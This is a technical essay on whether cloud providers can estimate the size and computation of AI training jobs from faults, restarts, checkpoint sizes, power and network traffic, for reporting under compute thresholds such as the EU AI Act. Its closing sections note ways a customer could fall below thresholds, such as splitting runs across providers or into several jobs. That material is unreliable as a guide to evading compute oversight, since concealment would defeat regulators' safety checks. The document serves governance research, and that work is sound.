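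SkeletonHunter looks for network faults on an Alibaba cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs. Alibaba creates the containers for each training task, so it knows which ones belong together. Each connection test in the sample data released with *SkeletonHunter* includes a customer ID and the IDs of both containers. But Alibaba does not know how the customer has divided the model, and that division determines which connections the job uses.

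SkeletonHunter measures the traffic through each network adapter once a second. Adapters in the same position in different replicas have bursts of traffic with the same rhythm, because their GPUs do the same work on different data. SkeletonHunter converts each adapter's traffic into a set of frequencies and groups adapters with similar frequencies. It favors groups of equal size and never puts two adapters from one server in the same group. For a job on 512 GPUs with eight replicas, it should find 64 groups of eight. The order of the bursts shows which pipeline stage comes first.

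Alibaba uses the result to decide which connections to test. For a job with 2,048 adapters, SkeletonHunter needs about 2,600 tests per round, compared with about 60,000 if every adapter tested all the others. In six months it found 4,816 network failures, and 98.2 percent of its alarms were correct. These figures measure how well it finds network faults but don't show whether it groups the adapters correctly. Liu and colleagues warn that the grouping can be wrong if a customer is only testing software or uses a new kind of parallelism.

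A provider might use the same rhythms to identify which machines form a job, since different jobs usually have steps of different lengths. Liu and colleagues did not need to try this. The method could fail for the 16 versions of a small model in the earlier example, because their step times might be nearly the same. LLMPrism would not have this problem, because the 16 jobs do not exchange data with each other.

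Tencent's monitoring system also keeps a list of the machines in each training task. *EROICA* (2026) describes a newer tool that profiles the training software on every machine in clusters of about 100,000 GPUs. Providers with this much access have little reason to use faults to infer which machines belong to a job. The inference would be most useful to a provider that rents out virtual machines or whole servers and leaves the customer to run the scheduler, but that provider may also see fewer of the faults.

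A company that trains on its own machines could test fault-based grouping with fairly little work, because it already has the scheduler's list of nodes for each job. It could group the nodes using only fault and restart times, then check the groups against the list. Delta's records would be a poor choice because three quarters of its jobs used a single GPU. Meta or ByteDance could run a much better test, especially if they included teams that run many similar jobs and often stop them all at once.

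## What do restart and checkpoint times show about a job?

A provider that knows which machines stop together could also time how long they stay idle and when they use its storage. Lablup recorded these times for a job that trained Solar Open, a language model with 102.6 billion parameters, on 480 GPUs (60 of its cluster's 63 nodes). Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes the model in detail, so it can be used to check what an outsider could have inferred from the times. The inferences here are calculated from Lablup's measurements, and no published work appears to have tested them on a provider's own records.

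### Eleven minutes between attempts

Lablup's scheduler could automatically restart a failed job after a delay, which the operators had set to about ten minutes. For automatic restarts, the median gap between attempts was 11 minutes, and the middle half of the gaps lasted 10 to 11 minutes. For manual restarts, the median was 2 minutes, but gaps ranged from 0 to 430 minutes because a job that failed at night or on a weekend could wait hours for someone to restart it. An observer who saw the same nodes start every 11 minutes could reasonably conclude that software was restarting them, but could not use the gap to estimate the number of GPUs.

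Ten-minute gaps also have other causes. *FailBench* (2026) compares methods for surviving faults. In its tests, when one process of an ordinary training job crashed, the remaining processes waited out PyTorch's full ten-minute timeout. A complete restart of Meta's job on about 100,000 GPUs also takes up to ten minutes.

The gap between two attempts can be much shorter than the time a job needs to recover, because an attempt can fail before training begins. Only 13 of 104 sessions that people started manually reached training, and only 4 of 12 series of automatic retries succeeded. One series had 30 consecutive failures after 25.4 hours of successful training. Retries also failed for hours after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed the GPU licences, so the job had fewer than the 60 nodes it needed. The median downtime between training sessions was 1.9 hours when an automatic retry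 restarted training and 3.3 hours when a person did, but the first figure comes from only four cases.

Failed attempts to start a job would help an observer tell which machines belong to the same group, since the same nodes start together repeatedly. But they would inflate an estimate of the job's GPU count based on how often it stops. Lablup recorded 224 multi-node sessions in 73 days. An observer who counted each session as an interruption and assumed 50,000 GPU-hours between interruptions would estimate about 6,400 GPUs instead of 480.

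Storage traffic could show which sessions got as far as training. In 20 that did, loading the checkpoint and the training data took a median of 31 minutes. The nodes' combined read rate rose to about 230 gigabytes a second, then fell almost to zero when training began, because each node kept its data in memory. A session that never began training, or never saved a checkpoint afterwards, probably failed early.

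Loading time is a poor guide to size. When Upstage first ran the job on 60 nodes, it took more than eight hours to start because every process tried to load the whole dataset. The team changed the software so that each process opened only the files it needed, and start-up time fell to about eight minutes on the same number of GPUs. The 31-minute median is longer, probably because it also includes loading the checkpoint.

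### From bytes to parameters

The nodes wrote about 1,295 gigabytes to shared storage for each checkpoint. To convert that into a number of parameters, an observer has to assume what the job saves. Upstage used AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. If the checkpoint contains the parameter and both averages as four-byte numbers, it needs 12 bytes per parameter. A second, two-byte copy of the parameter would make 14. The estimates are then

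1,295 billion bytes / 14 ≈ 92 billion parameters

1,295 billion bytes / 12 ≈ 108 billion parameters

The true number, 102.6 billion, is within this range and corresponds to 12.6 bytes per parameter.

The total number of bytes is slightly uncertain because it is Lablup's average of 20.55 gigabytes per node multiplied by 63 nodes, and only 60 were training. Multiplying by 60 gives 1,233 gigabytes, or almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. Lablup also reports that 48 nodes wrote about 26 gigabytes each and the other 12 about 2 gigabytes each, for a total of about 1,270 gigabytes. These differences matter little here, since even the lowest total gives at least 88 billion parameters.

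A wrong assumption about a checkpoint's contents matters much more. An optimizer that keeps one running average instead of two needs only 8 bytes per parameter, so an observer who assumed 12 to 14 would underestimate the model's size by 33 to 43 percent. If a team saved only the parameters, in two-byte form, the estimate for the same model would be 15 to 17 billion parameters. If several replicas saved identical copies, the observer would overestimate the size. Solar Open's training used six replicas, and if each had saved everything, the estimate would have been 555 to 648 billion.

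The observer also needs to measure individual checkpoints. Storage use on the cluster grew by about 510 terabytes over 55 days, during which Lablup detected 523 checkpoints. That averages 0.98 terabytes per checkpoint, which implies a model of only 70 to 81 billion parameters. The estimate is presumably low because the team deleted some files. The amount of data read at restart is an even worse guide to checkpoint size. At the average speed and duration that Lablup reports, the nodes would have read about 300 terabytes each time they loaded, more than 200 times the size of a checkpoint. Most of that was presumably training data, some of it read repeatedly.

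Even a correct parameter count is weak evidence of how many GPUs a job used. Solar Open used about 5 GPUs per billion parameters, Beam used 12, and Llama 3 used up to 40. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that its training kept the optimizer state and a copy of the parameters as four-byte numbers. At 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, each Beam checkpoint would be 6 to 7 terabytes. At the same rate, each Llama 3 checkpoint would be 5 to 6 terabytes, although Llama 3's training used almost three times as many GPUs.

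Checkpoint size doesn't show how much computing a job needs either. Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 12 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). A conventional model with checkpoints of the same size uses all its parameters for each token, so it would need roughly eight or nine times as much computing per token.

### Nodes that save together

In the main phase of training, the job saved a checkpoint every 133.5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes over 466 checkpoints. Lablup identified the saves by finding when the nodes together wrote more than 20 gigabytes a second. GPU activity dipped at the same times. Lablup measured the writes on the nodes, but a provider's storage servers could record the same bursts.

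In 87.9 percent of the 406 bursts that Lablup measured in detail, at least 50 nodes were writing at once. An observer who counted 50 nodes would conclude that the job had at least 400 GPUs, which is one sixth below the true number. The observer would see three joint saves in less than seven hours, but would need about a week to see three joint stops, because the job failed on average every 56.2 hours.

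Several jobs could write together if their software saved by the clock, for example every hour on the hour. Jobs that save after a fixed number of steps should drift apart, because they rarely run at exactly the same speed. Solar Open's team probably used a fixed number of steps. Upstage gives a speed of 7,200 tokens a second, which must be per GPU, and a batch of 55 million tokens. This gives

55 million / (480 × 7,200) ≈ 15.9 seconds per step

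An interval of 133.5 minutes is then about 503 steps, so the team most likely saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. An observer who guessed 500 could calculate the time per step almost exactly, while a guess of 1,000 would give half the true time. The observer could not tell from storage traffic alone which guess was right.

The time between the last checkpoint and a stop can also help separate planned stops from failures. Across 23 runs that ended abnormally, Lablup calculated an average of 0.98 hours, close to the 1.1 hours expected if stops came at random in the main phase. But some runs ended only three to six minutes after a checkpoint, and Lablup attributes those stops to operators, who had presumably waited for the save. A random failure would come within six minutes after a checkpoint only about once in 22 times, so a provider could treat such a stop as probably planned. This would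 remove some of the restarts that make a job look too large.

### Can the checkpoint interval reveal the failure rate?

The Young/Daly formula, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly refined in 2006, balances the time spent saving checkpoints against the work repeated after a failure. Let T be the interval between checkpoints, δ the time needed to save one, and M the average time between failures of the whole job. This M is in hours, so it equals the GPU-hours between interruptions divided by the number of GPUs. The share of time lost is roughly

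δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a failure comes every M hours on average and loses half an interval. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

optimal interval = √(2δM)

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives two slightly longer versions of the formula. Both add the save time to the interval, and Daly's also adds the recovery time to M. For Solar Open's training, these changes would lengthen the optimal interval by less than a minute.

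Lablup estimated M by dividing 1,294 hours of training by the 23 abnormal endings, which gives 56.2 hours. It could not time the saves directly because its monitoring took a measurement only every 30 seconds, so it counted how many consecutive measurements each burst of writing covered. The average was 1.6 in the main phase, which implies a save time of about 18 seconds, or 0.005 hours. The optimal interval between saves was therefore √(2 × 0.005 × 56.2) = 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes, which is a third of the interval the team used.

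An observer who assumed that the team had chosen the optimal interval would turn the formula around:

M = T² / (2δ) = 2.225² / (2 × 0.005) ≈ 495 hours

This figure of 495 hours is about nine times the measured 56.2 hours between failures, and a job that fails less often appears to use fewer GPUs. For 480 GPUs, 56.2 hours is about 27,000 GPU-hours between failures. Even an observer who knew that figure exactly would estimate 27,000 / 495, or about 55 GPUs. The next table applies the same calculation to later phases, in which the team trained on longer texts.

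| Phase, by maximum text length | Interval | Save time | Implied M | Implied GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 133.5 minutes | 18 seconds | 495 hours | 55 |
| 32,000 tokens | 199 minutes | 31.7 seconds | 625 hours | 43 |
| 100,000 tokens | 81.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 111 hours | 243 |

All three phases ran on the same 480 GPUs. The checkpoint interval grew in the second phase because each step took longer, and it came closer to the optimum in the third.

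The method is fragile because a poorly chosen interval loses the customer little time but makes the estimate very inaccurate. If the interval is r times the optimal one, the lost time grows by a factor of (r + 1/r)/2, while the implied M grows by a factor of r². With r = 3, the factors are 1.7 and 9. In the main phase, 2.2 percent of the time was lost by saving every 133.5 minutes, compared with 1.3 percent at the optimal interval. Many teams would accept that loss so they could save after a round number of steps.

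The measured M may also be too low, because the 23 abnormal endings seem to include some that operators caused. If we count only the 17 failures that Lablup logged separately, M would be 76 hours, and the implied job would be 6.5 times too small instead of nine times.

Storage traffic is also an imperfect measure of δ, because the formula needs the time for which training pauses, while the traffic shows how long the nodes write. Solar Open's nodes first copied the data from the GPUs to ordinary memory and then sent it to storage. If training resumed before the writing finished, the true δ was shorter than 18 seconds, which would raise the implied M and lower the estimate of the job's size further.

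Within this one job, the implied M was between 2 and 11 times the measured value, so a provider may not be able to correct reliably for customers' habits by measuring how far their checkpoint intervals usually are from the optimum. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that the team also changed how often it saved checkpoints when it relaunched the job for the last fifth of its pretraining steps.

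### Do larger jobs take longer to restart?

Before training can resume after a restart, NCCL has to set up connections between the GPUs, which clearly takes longer when there are more of them. Salpekar and colleagues found that this took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so six times as many GPUs needed almost 12 times as long. The researchers could not repeat these measurements to average out random variation because large experiments are so expensive.

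*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), another paper on Meta's systems, explains the growth. In standard NCCL, every GPU has to contact the same process, one after another, so the last of 100,000 GPUs waits 100 seconds to connect. The time to work out the network's layout grows with the square of the number of GPUs and reaches 10 seconds at 48,000. Start-up on 96,000 GPUs takes more than four minutes in all, but Meta's changes to the software made it up to 11 times faster.

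Software can affect a job's start-up time more than the number of GPUs does. On ByteDance's MegaScale system, Jiang and colleagues measured a start-up time of 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. Replacing the step that synchronized the processes reduced it to 361 seconds, and avoiding unnecessary waits brought it below 5 seconds. With both changes, a job on more than 10,000 GPUs started in less than 30 seconds. An observer relying on Meta's measurements would have estimated that the original 2,048-GPU job used far more than 98,000 GPUs.

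An outsider would usually see only the total restart time, which includes other steps besides making connections. On Meta's cluster, finding a replacement GPU can take up to five minutes if the job first returns all its GPUs to the company's internal cloud. Keeping standby machines ready, as ByteDance does, avoids most of that delay. The first training step then takes several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software has to compile code and load the first batches of data.

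The slowest steps also differ between jobs. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a job on only 128 GPUs that took 51 minutes to start, including 30 minutes of compiling. *PHOENIX* reports that an ordinary restart from a checkpoint took 150 seconds in a test on 64 nodes with a 2.3-billion-parameter model. The table lists these times in order of job size. The times cover different parts of the restart, and an outsider would also find those parts hard to separate.

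| Job | Size | What the time includes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 64 nodes | Restart from a checkpoint | 2.5 minutes |
| Recommendation model | 128 GPUs | Scheduling, start-up and compiling | 51 minutes |
| Solar Open | 480 GPUs | Loading after a session starts | 31 minutes (median) |
| Beam | 6,144 GPUs | Detecting the failure to the first resumed step | 9.7 minutes (median) |
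| Meta's large job | 98,000 GPUs | Full restart | Up to 10 minutes |

Beam's restart looked almost as long as Meta's, although Meta's job had 16 times as many GPUs. Detecting the failure, stopping the job and rescheduling it took 5.5 of Beam's 9.7 minutes. The job then took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of full speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. In 19 cases it crashed again before getting back to speed. An observer who waited for normal power use or network traffic before calling the job restarted would therefore record a much longer restart than the team did.

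### Restarting one replica out of twelve

Meta's job on 100,000 GPUs would have only 44 percent of its time left for training, with a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart after each. Meta's replica-based system, FT-HSDP, avoids most of these full restarts. Solar Open's training also used replicas (six groups of ten nodes each), but all six had to restart after a failure.

Because a group of GPUs using NCCL cannot simply drop a member and continue, Meta wrote its own software to exchange gradients between replicas. The GPUs still transfer the data, but the CPUs track which replicas are healthy and set up new connections when one leaves or returns. NCCL handles only the communication inside each replica.

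After a failure, the GPUs in each remaining replica check whether they all finished exchanging gradients. If they did, the replica updates its model and moves on. If not, it discards the gradients and retries the step. A replica that falls a step behind the others catches up the same way a restarted one does, by copying the current state during one step and contributing zeros at the end of it.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the system on 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four buildings. When they shut down one replica, the whole job stalled for about three minutes and then continued with the other 11. The stall included a 60-second timeout and about 20 seconds to repeat the failed step. A safeguard against sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. They have fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power-related delay, so they expect future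 stalls to last about a minute and a half.

They calculate the gain by assuming that a failed replica still needs ten minutes to recover. The job stops for three of those minutes and runs on 11 of its 12 replicas for the other seven. It then has eight minutes at full strength before the next failure:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The paper prints 11/18 where the calculation needs 11/12, but its result of 80 percent is correct for the assumptions. The calculation leaves out the delay when a failed replica rejoins, which held up the other replicas for about 100 seconds in the test. Including that delay lowers the effective training time to 71 percent, or to about 78 percent with the shorter stall that Salpekar and colleagues expect. All of these figures are projections from a short test. Even 71 percent would be a large improvement over 44 percent, which would be lower still if it counted work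 repeated from the last checkpoint.

An observer who counted the machines that restarted would find 1,024 nodes, or 8,192 GPUs, which is one replica and a twelfth of the job. Later failures would restart other replicas, and each replica would restart about every 3.6 hours on average. The job would look like 12 separate jobs on 8,192 GPUs each to an observer who saw only its restarts.

Counting the nodes that save checkpoints would lead to the same mistake. Each replica holds a full copy of the model, so only one needs to write it to storage. The checkpoint's size would still indicate the whole model's size. In Solar Open's training, most nodes wrote a share of the checkpoint. If a single replica had saved it, the observer would have counted 10 nodes instead of at least 50.

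A provider might still be able to detect that the 12 replicas are connected. All of them pause when one fails and again when it rejoins, so traffic between them should stop at the same moments. Power readings would be less useful if a system like Meta's smooths out the drop in power. Lablup's monitoring takes a measurement every 30 seconds, so it would record only about three during a 90-second stall, and Meta hopes to shorten the stall further by detecting failures faster. The returning replica also copies its state from the others over the network, so a provider that recorded those transfers could link the replicas even if it had missed the pause.

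Other companies and researchers are also moving away from full restarts. Salpekar and colleagues cite Google's statement that its Gemini training continues on fewer groups of chips after a local failure. In a test on 64 nodes, *PHOENIX* replaced a failed node and resumed training in about 30 seconds. The job saved to permanent storage only every 5,000 steps, or about every 2.9 hours. *Leto* describes an existing method that recovered a job on 64 GPUs in tens of seconds by keeping checkpoints in the machines' memory and a spare node partly prepared. A provider watching its storage servers would see little or no sign of such a recovery.

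## Could a provider rely on these patterns to report a large training run?

Some legal rules for AI models depend on how much computation went into training them, usually measured in floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). Governments could ask cloud providers to report customers whose jobs exceed a limit, or to check what customers report. A provider would then have to estimate a job's total operations, and fault and restart records are one possible source for that estimate.

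### Rules that depend on computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, says the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission after reaching the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

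These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's May 2026 amendment to the Act delayed rules for high-risk AI systems but left this enforcement date in place, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

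The Act requires the model's developer, which it calls the "provider", to give notice, not the cloud company that rents out the GPUs. Erben and colleagues suggest, however, that cloud companies could check developers' figures without seeing proprietary information.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, the duty would have begun when the provider gained knowledge of such a transaction. It is unclear whether a pattern of machines stopping together would have counted as knowledge. The proposal also left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical definition of a large model later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address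 Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

The department does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal, which was based partly on Executive Order 14110. That order also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but it was in effect only until January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

A newer American rule limits computing capacity instead of training operations. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers of advanced chips have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 has about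 15,800 of these units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule aims to stop companies from renting chips abroad to get around limits on buying them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A provider can check its rental contracts against this kind of limit without knowing what the customer's jobs do.

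### From GPUs to operations

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways for developers to estimate training computation. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of GPUs, the time, the peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the GPUs actually reach. If utilization is an average over productive time only, the formula also needs the effective training time:

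operations = GPUs × seconds × effective training time × peak speed × utilization

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. For Llama 3's 54 days on 16,384 H100s, with 90 percent effective training time and an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the formula gives

16,384 × (54 × 86,400) × 0.9 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵

This estimate is almost three times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the job would have passed after about 20 days. It looks reasonable because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 38 to 43 percent utilization and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for all of pretraining, and the 54 days covered only part of that.

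If a provider had to estimate the number of GPUs from the job's 419 unexpected stops, the answer could be anywhere from 2,600 to 26,800, because published values of M, the GPU-hours between interruptions, run from about 8,000 to 83,000. The compute estimate would then range from 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the provider could not tell whether the job was above or below the threshold. By comparison, the Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30 percent.

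Watching the job for longer would not solve this. The estimated number of GPUs is kM/T, where k is the number of stops and T is the hours of running. Multiplying by the running time again to get operations cancels T:

operations = k × M × 3,600 × effective training time × peak speed × utilization

The stops measure kM, the job's total GPU-hours. A provider already knows how many GPU-hours a customer has rented because it bills for them.

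Utilization is harder to determine, and neither bills nor fault logs contain it. Solar Open was trained on B200 GPUs, each of which processed 7,200 tokens a second, using 12 billion parameters per token. At about six operations per parameter per token, each GPU performed 518 trillion operations a second, or 23 percent of its peak speed. A provider that assumed 40 percent utilization would have overestimated the number of operations by about 70 percent.

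The peak speed also depends on the number format. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, and an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have used 8-bit formats for large training runs. A provider that assumes 16-bit arithmetic could therefore be wrong by up to a factor of two.

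Under the Commission's guidelines, the total counted toward the EU threshold also includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate non-public training data. It excludes model evaluations and failed experiments whose results the developer discards. Two customers could therefore run the same GPUs for the same number of hours and have quite different totals counted toward the threshold.

The Commission's other method, for conventional language models, multiplies the parameter count by the number of training tokens, then by six. A provider might estimate the parameter count from the size of a checkpoint, but its storage records would not show how many tokens the model had processed.

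### What can a provider observe?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers check large customers much as banks check theirs. Drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers, they conclude that providers could probably recognise large-scale training and estimate how many operations it uses from data most of them already have. Billing records include the type and number of GPUs and the hours of use, and are hard for customers to alter. Providers also measure power and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy, and some measure how busy each GPU is. They do not normally inspect a customer's code or data. The ten kinds of evidence that Heim and colleagues say a provider might use do not include faults or restarts.

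The number of GPUs a customer rents limits how much computation its job can perform. Even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a customer would need about 2,170 H100s to perform 10²⁵ operations in 54 days. At the utilization and effective training time assumed for Llama 3, it would need about 6,000. A provider can therefore rule out most of its customers by checking how many GPUs they rent, without using fault logs.

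For the remaining customers, the provider has to find out whether the GPUs are training a model. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier that does this using nine basic measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, which NVIDIA's software can read once a second without slowing the job. On ordinary workloads, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognised 98.9 percent of training runs and mistook 3.1 percent of other runs for training. But the measurements come through the GPU's driver, so a provider would need the cooperation of any customers who run the driver themselves.

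Power meters avoid that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one H200 GPU ten million times a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models it had not seen. The optimizer's parameter updates were especially easy to recognise.

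A probe on every GPU would be expensive, but one meter for a whole facility may be enough. Synchronous training makes power rise and fall with each step, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm as the time per step drifts. In simulated power data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate when the operator had declared that the machines were doing inference. It still needs a test in a working data centre, and the meter must take at least two readings a second, far more than Lablup's monitoring takes.

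All these figures describe customers who make no attempt to hide their work, and deliberate concealment would make errors more common.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | GPUs rented and hours of use | Number and type of jobs |
| Scheduler data | Each job's nodes, start and end | Utilization; often only the customer has the data |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchange data | Exact number of operations |
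| Power and GPU activity | Whether machines are probably training | Which machines share a job |
| Faults and restarts | Which machines stop together | What the machines do between stops |

Scheduler data are the best evidence of a job's size. Network traffic is the next best, as LLMPrism's test showed. Joint stops are most useful to a provider that has neither.

Suppose a customer rents 16,384 H100s for 54 days. One job using all of them would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, while 16 equal jobs would perform only 1.7 × 10²⁴ each, well below the threshold. The bill is the same either way. If all 2,048 nodes repeatedly stop together, the customer is probably running one job. Separate stops are weaker evidence of several jobs, because a large job may restart in parts.

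Even a single group of machines may train several models in turn. Three equal runs would each use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The switch between models might look like any other planned restart, although a sudden change in checkpoint size would be a clue.

### Other work on coupled machines

GPUs can also stop together during inference, when a model is answering users' questions. A large model may be split across many GPUs, and one fault can then stop them all. But a service with many users normally runs many separate copies of the model, each on a small part of the fleet, so a hardware fault should stop only one copy. If thousands of GPUs stop after a single fault, inference is an unlikely explanation, unless the copies all depend on the same failed service.

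Scientific simulations are harder to rule out. A simulation of the climate or a nuclear reaction can divide its work among thousands of GPUs, exchange results at every time step and save checkpoints, so its faults and restarts could look the same as those of a training job. Power measurements would help, since Gargiulo and Kulp's test included programs unrelated to AI. The provider may also know whether the customer is a weather service or an AI company.

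Reinforcement learning can cause the opposite mistake, because a provider that counted only the nodes that stop together could miss the GPUs that generate practice answers. Those GPUs made up most of the job in Beam's case. The missing computation probably counts towards the EU total, because the Commission's guidelines include computation used to generate private training data. Erben and colleagues warn that the boundary between training and inference becomes harder to draw as more of a model's ability comes from this kind of computation.

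### Do short jobs fail often enough?

A job that never fails leaves no joint stops to study, which is a serious problem for small jobs but hardly matters near the EU threshold. At the utilization and effective training time assumed above, 10²⁵ operations take about 7.8 million GPU-hours on H100s. With an M of 50,000, the job would stop about 156 times, whether it ran on 6,000 GPUs for 54 days or on 100,000 GPUs for a little over three days. Even with an M of 83,000, it would stop about 94 times.

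Smaller jobs are easier to miss. WilmerHale describes a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. A job of that size would stop only 1.6 times on average and would have about a one in five chance of finishing without a stop. A fine-tuning job on 1,000 GPUs for one day would have a 62 percent chance of doing so, yet its operations count towards the model's total.

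Fault records also come too late for some purposes. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining, before the job has had any faults. A provider can see a large reservation at that point.

### Training at several providers

A customer may use more than one provider, for example because no single provider has enough GPUs available. If four providers each supplied a quarter of the GPUs in the Llama 3 example, each would see about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. A customer could also pretrain a model at one provider and fine-tune it at another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that classifying workloads becomes less accurate when training is spread over several providers.

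If a training run were split across providers and its parts trained in step, a fault at one provider would also stop machines at the others. The providers could detect this by comparing stop times, which would require sharing records about their customers. Heim and colleagues suggest a system for exchanging such data without revealing more than necessary, but they warn that it could raise problems of commercial secrecy and competition law. Comparing stop times would not connect a pretraining job with a fine-tuning job that ran months later.

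Some training involves no outside provider. Meta runs its largest jobs on its own machines, so a reporting rule for cloud companies would depend on Meta to report itself. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower protections for such cases.

### False alarms and confidentiality

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a lower error rate, 3.1 percent, but it can still produce many false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs. The classifier would correctly flag about 20 jobs and wrongly flag about 30. If the provider first used billing records to narrow the list to 20 large jobs, half of them training, it could expect about one false alarm for every three such lists.

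No one has measured comparable error rates for fault logs. Before relying on these logs, a provider would have to test them on jobs whose size and purpose it knew, including inference and scientific work.

A false report could delay a customer's work or force it to explain a confidential project to a regulator. A missed training run could leave a powerful model without legally required safety checks. A provider that lowers its standard of evidence to catch more runs will also report more customers by mistake.

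Even accurate monitoring reduces customers' privacy. The times of stops and restarts can show when a company began a large project and how well it is going, though they do not reveal a model's parameters or training data. Providers collect these records to repair machines, and Heim and colleagues say that providers would need to explain any wider use in their terms of service. Reports about foreign customers could also conflict with privacy law in the customer's country.

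Heim and colleagues propose that a provider start by confirming who the customer is, asking what the machines are for, and checking the answer against its own records. If a customer has declared 16 separate experiments but single faults keep stopping all of its nodes, the provider can ask about that discrepancy before reporting the customer.
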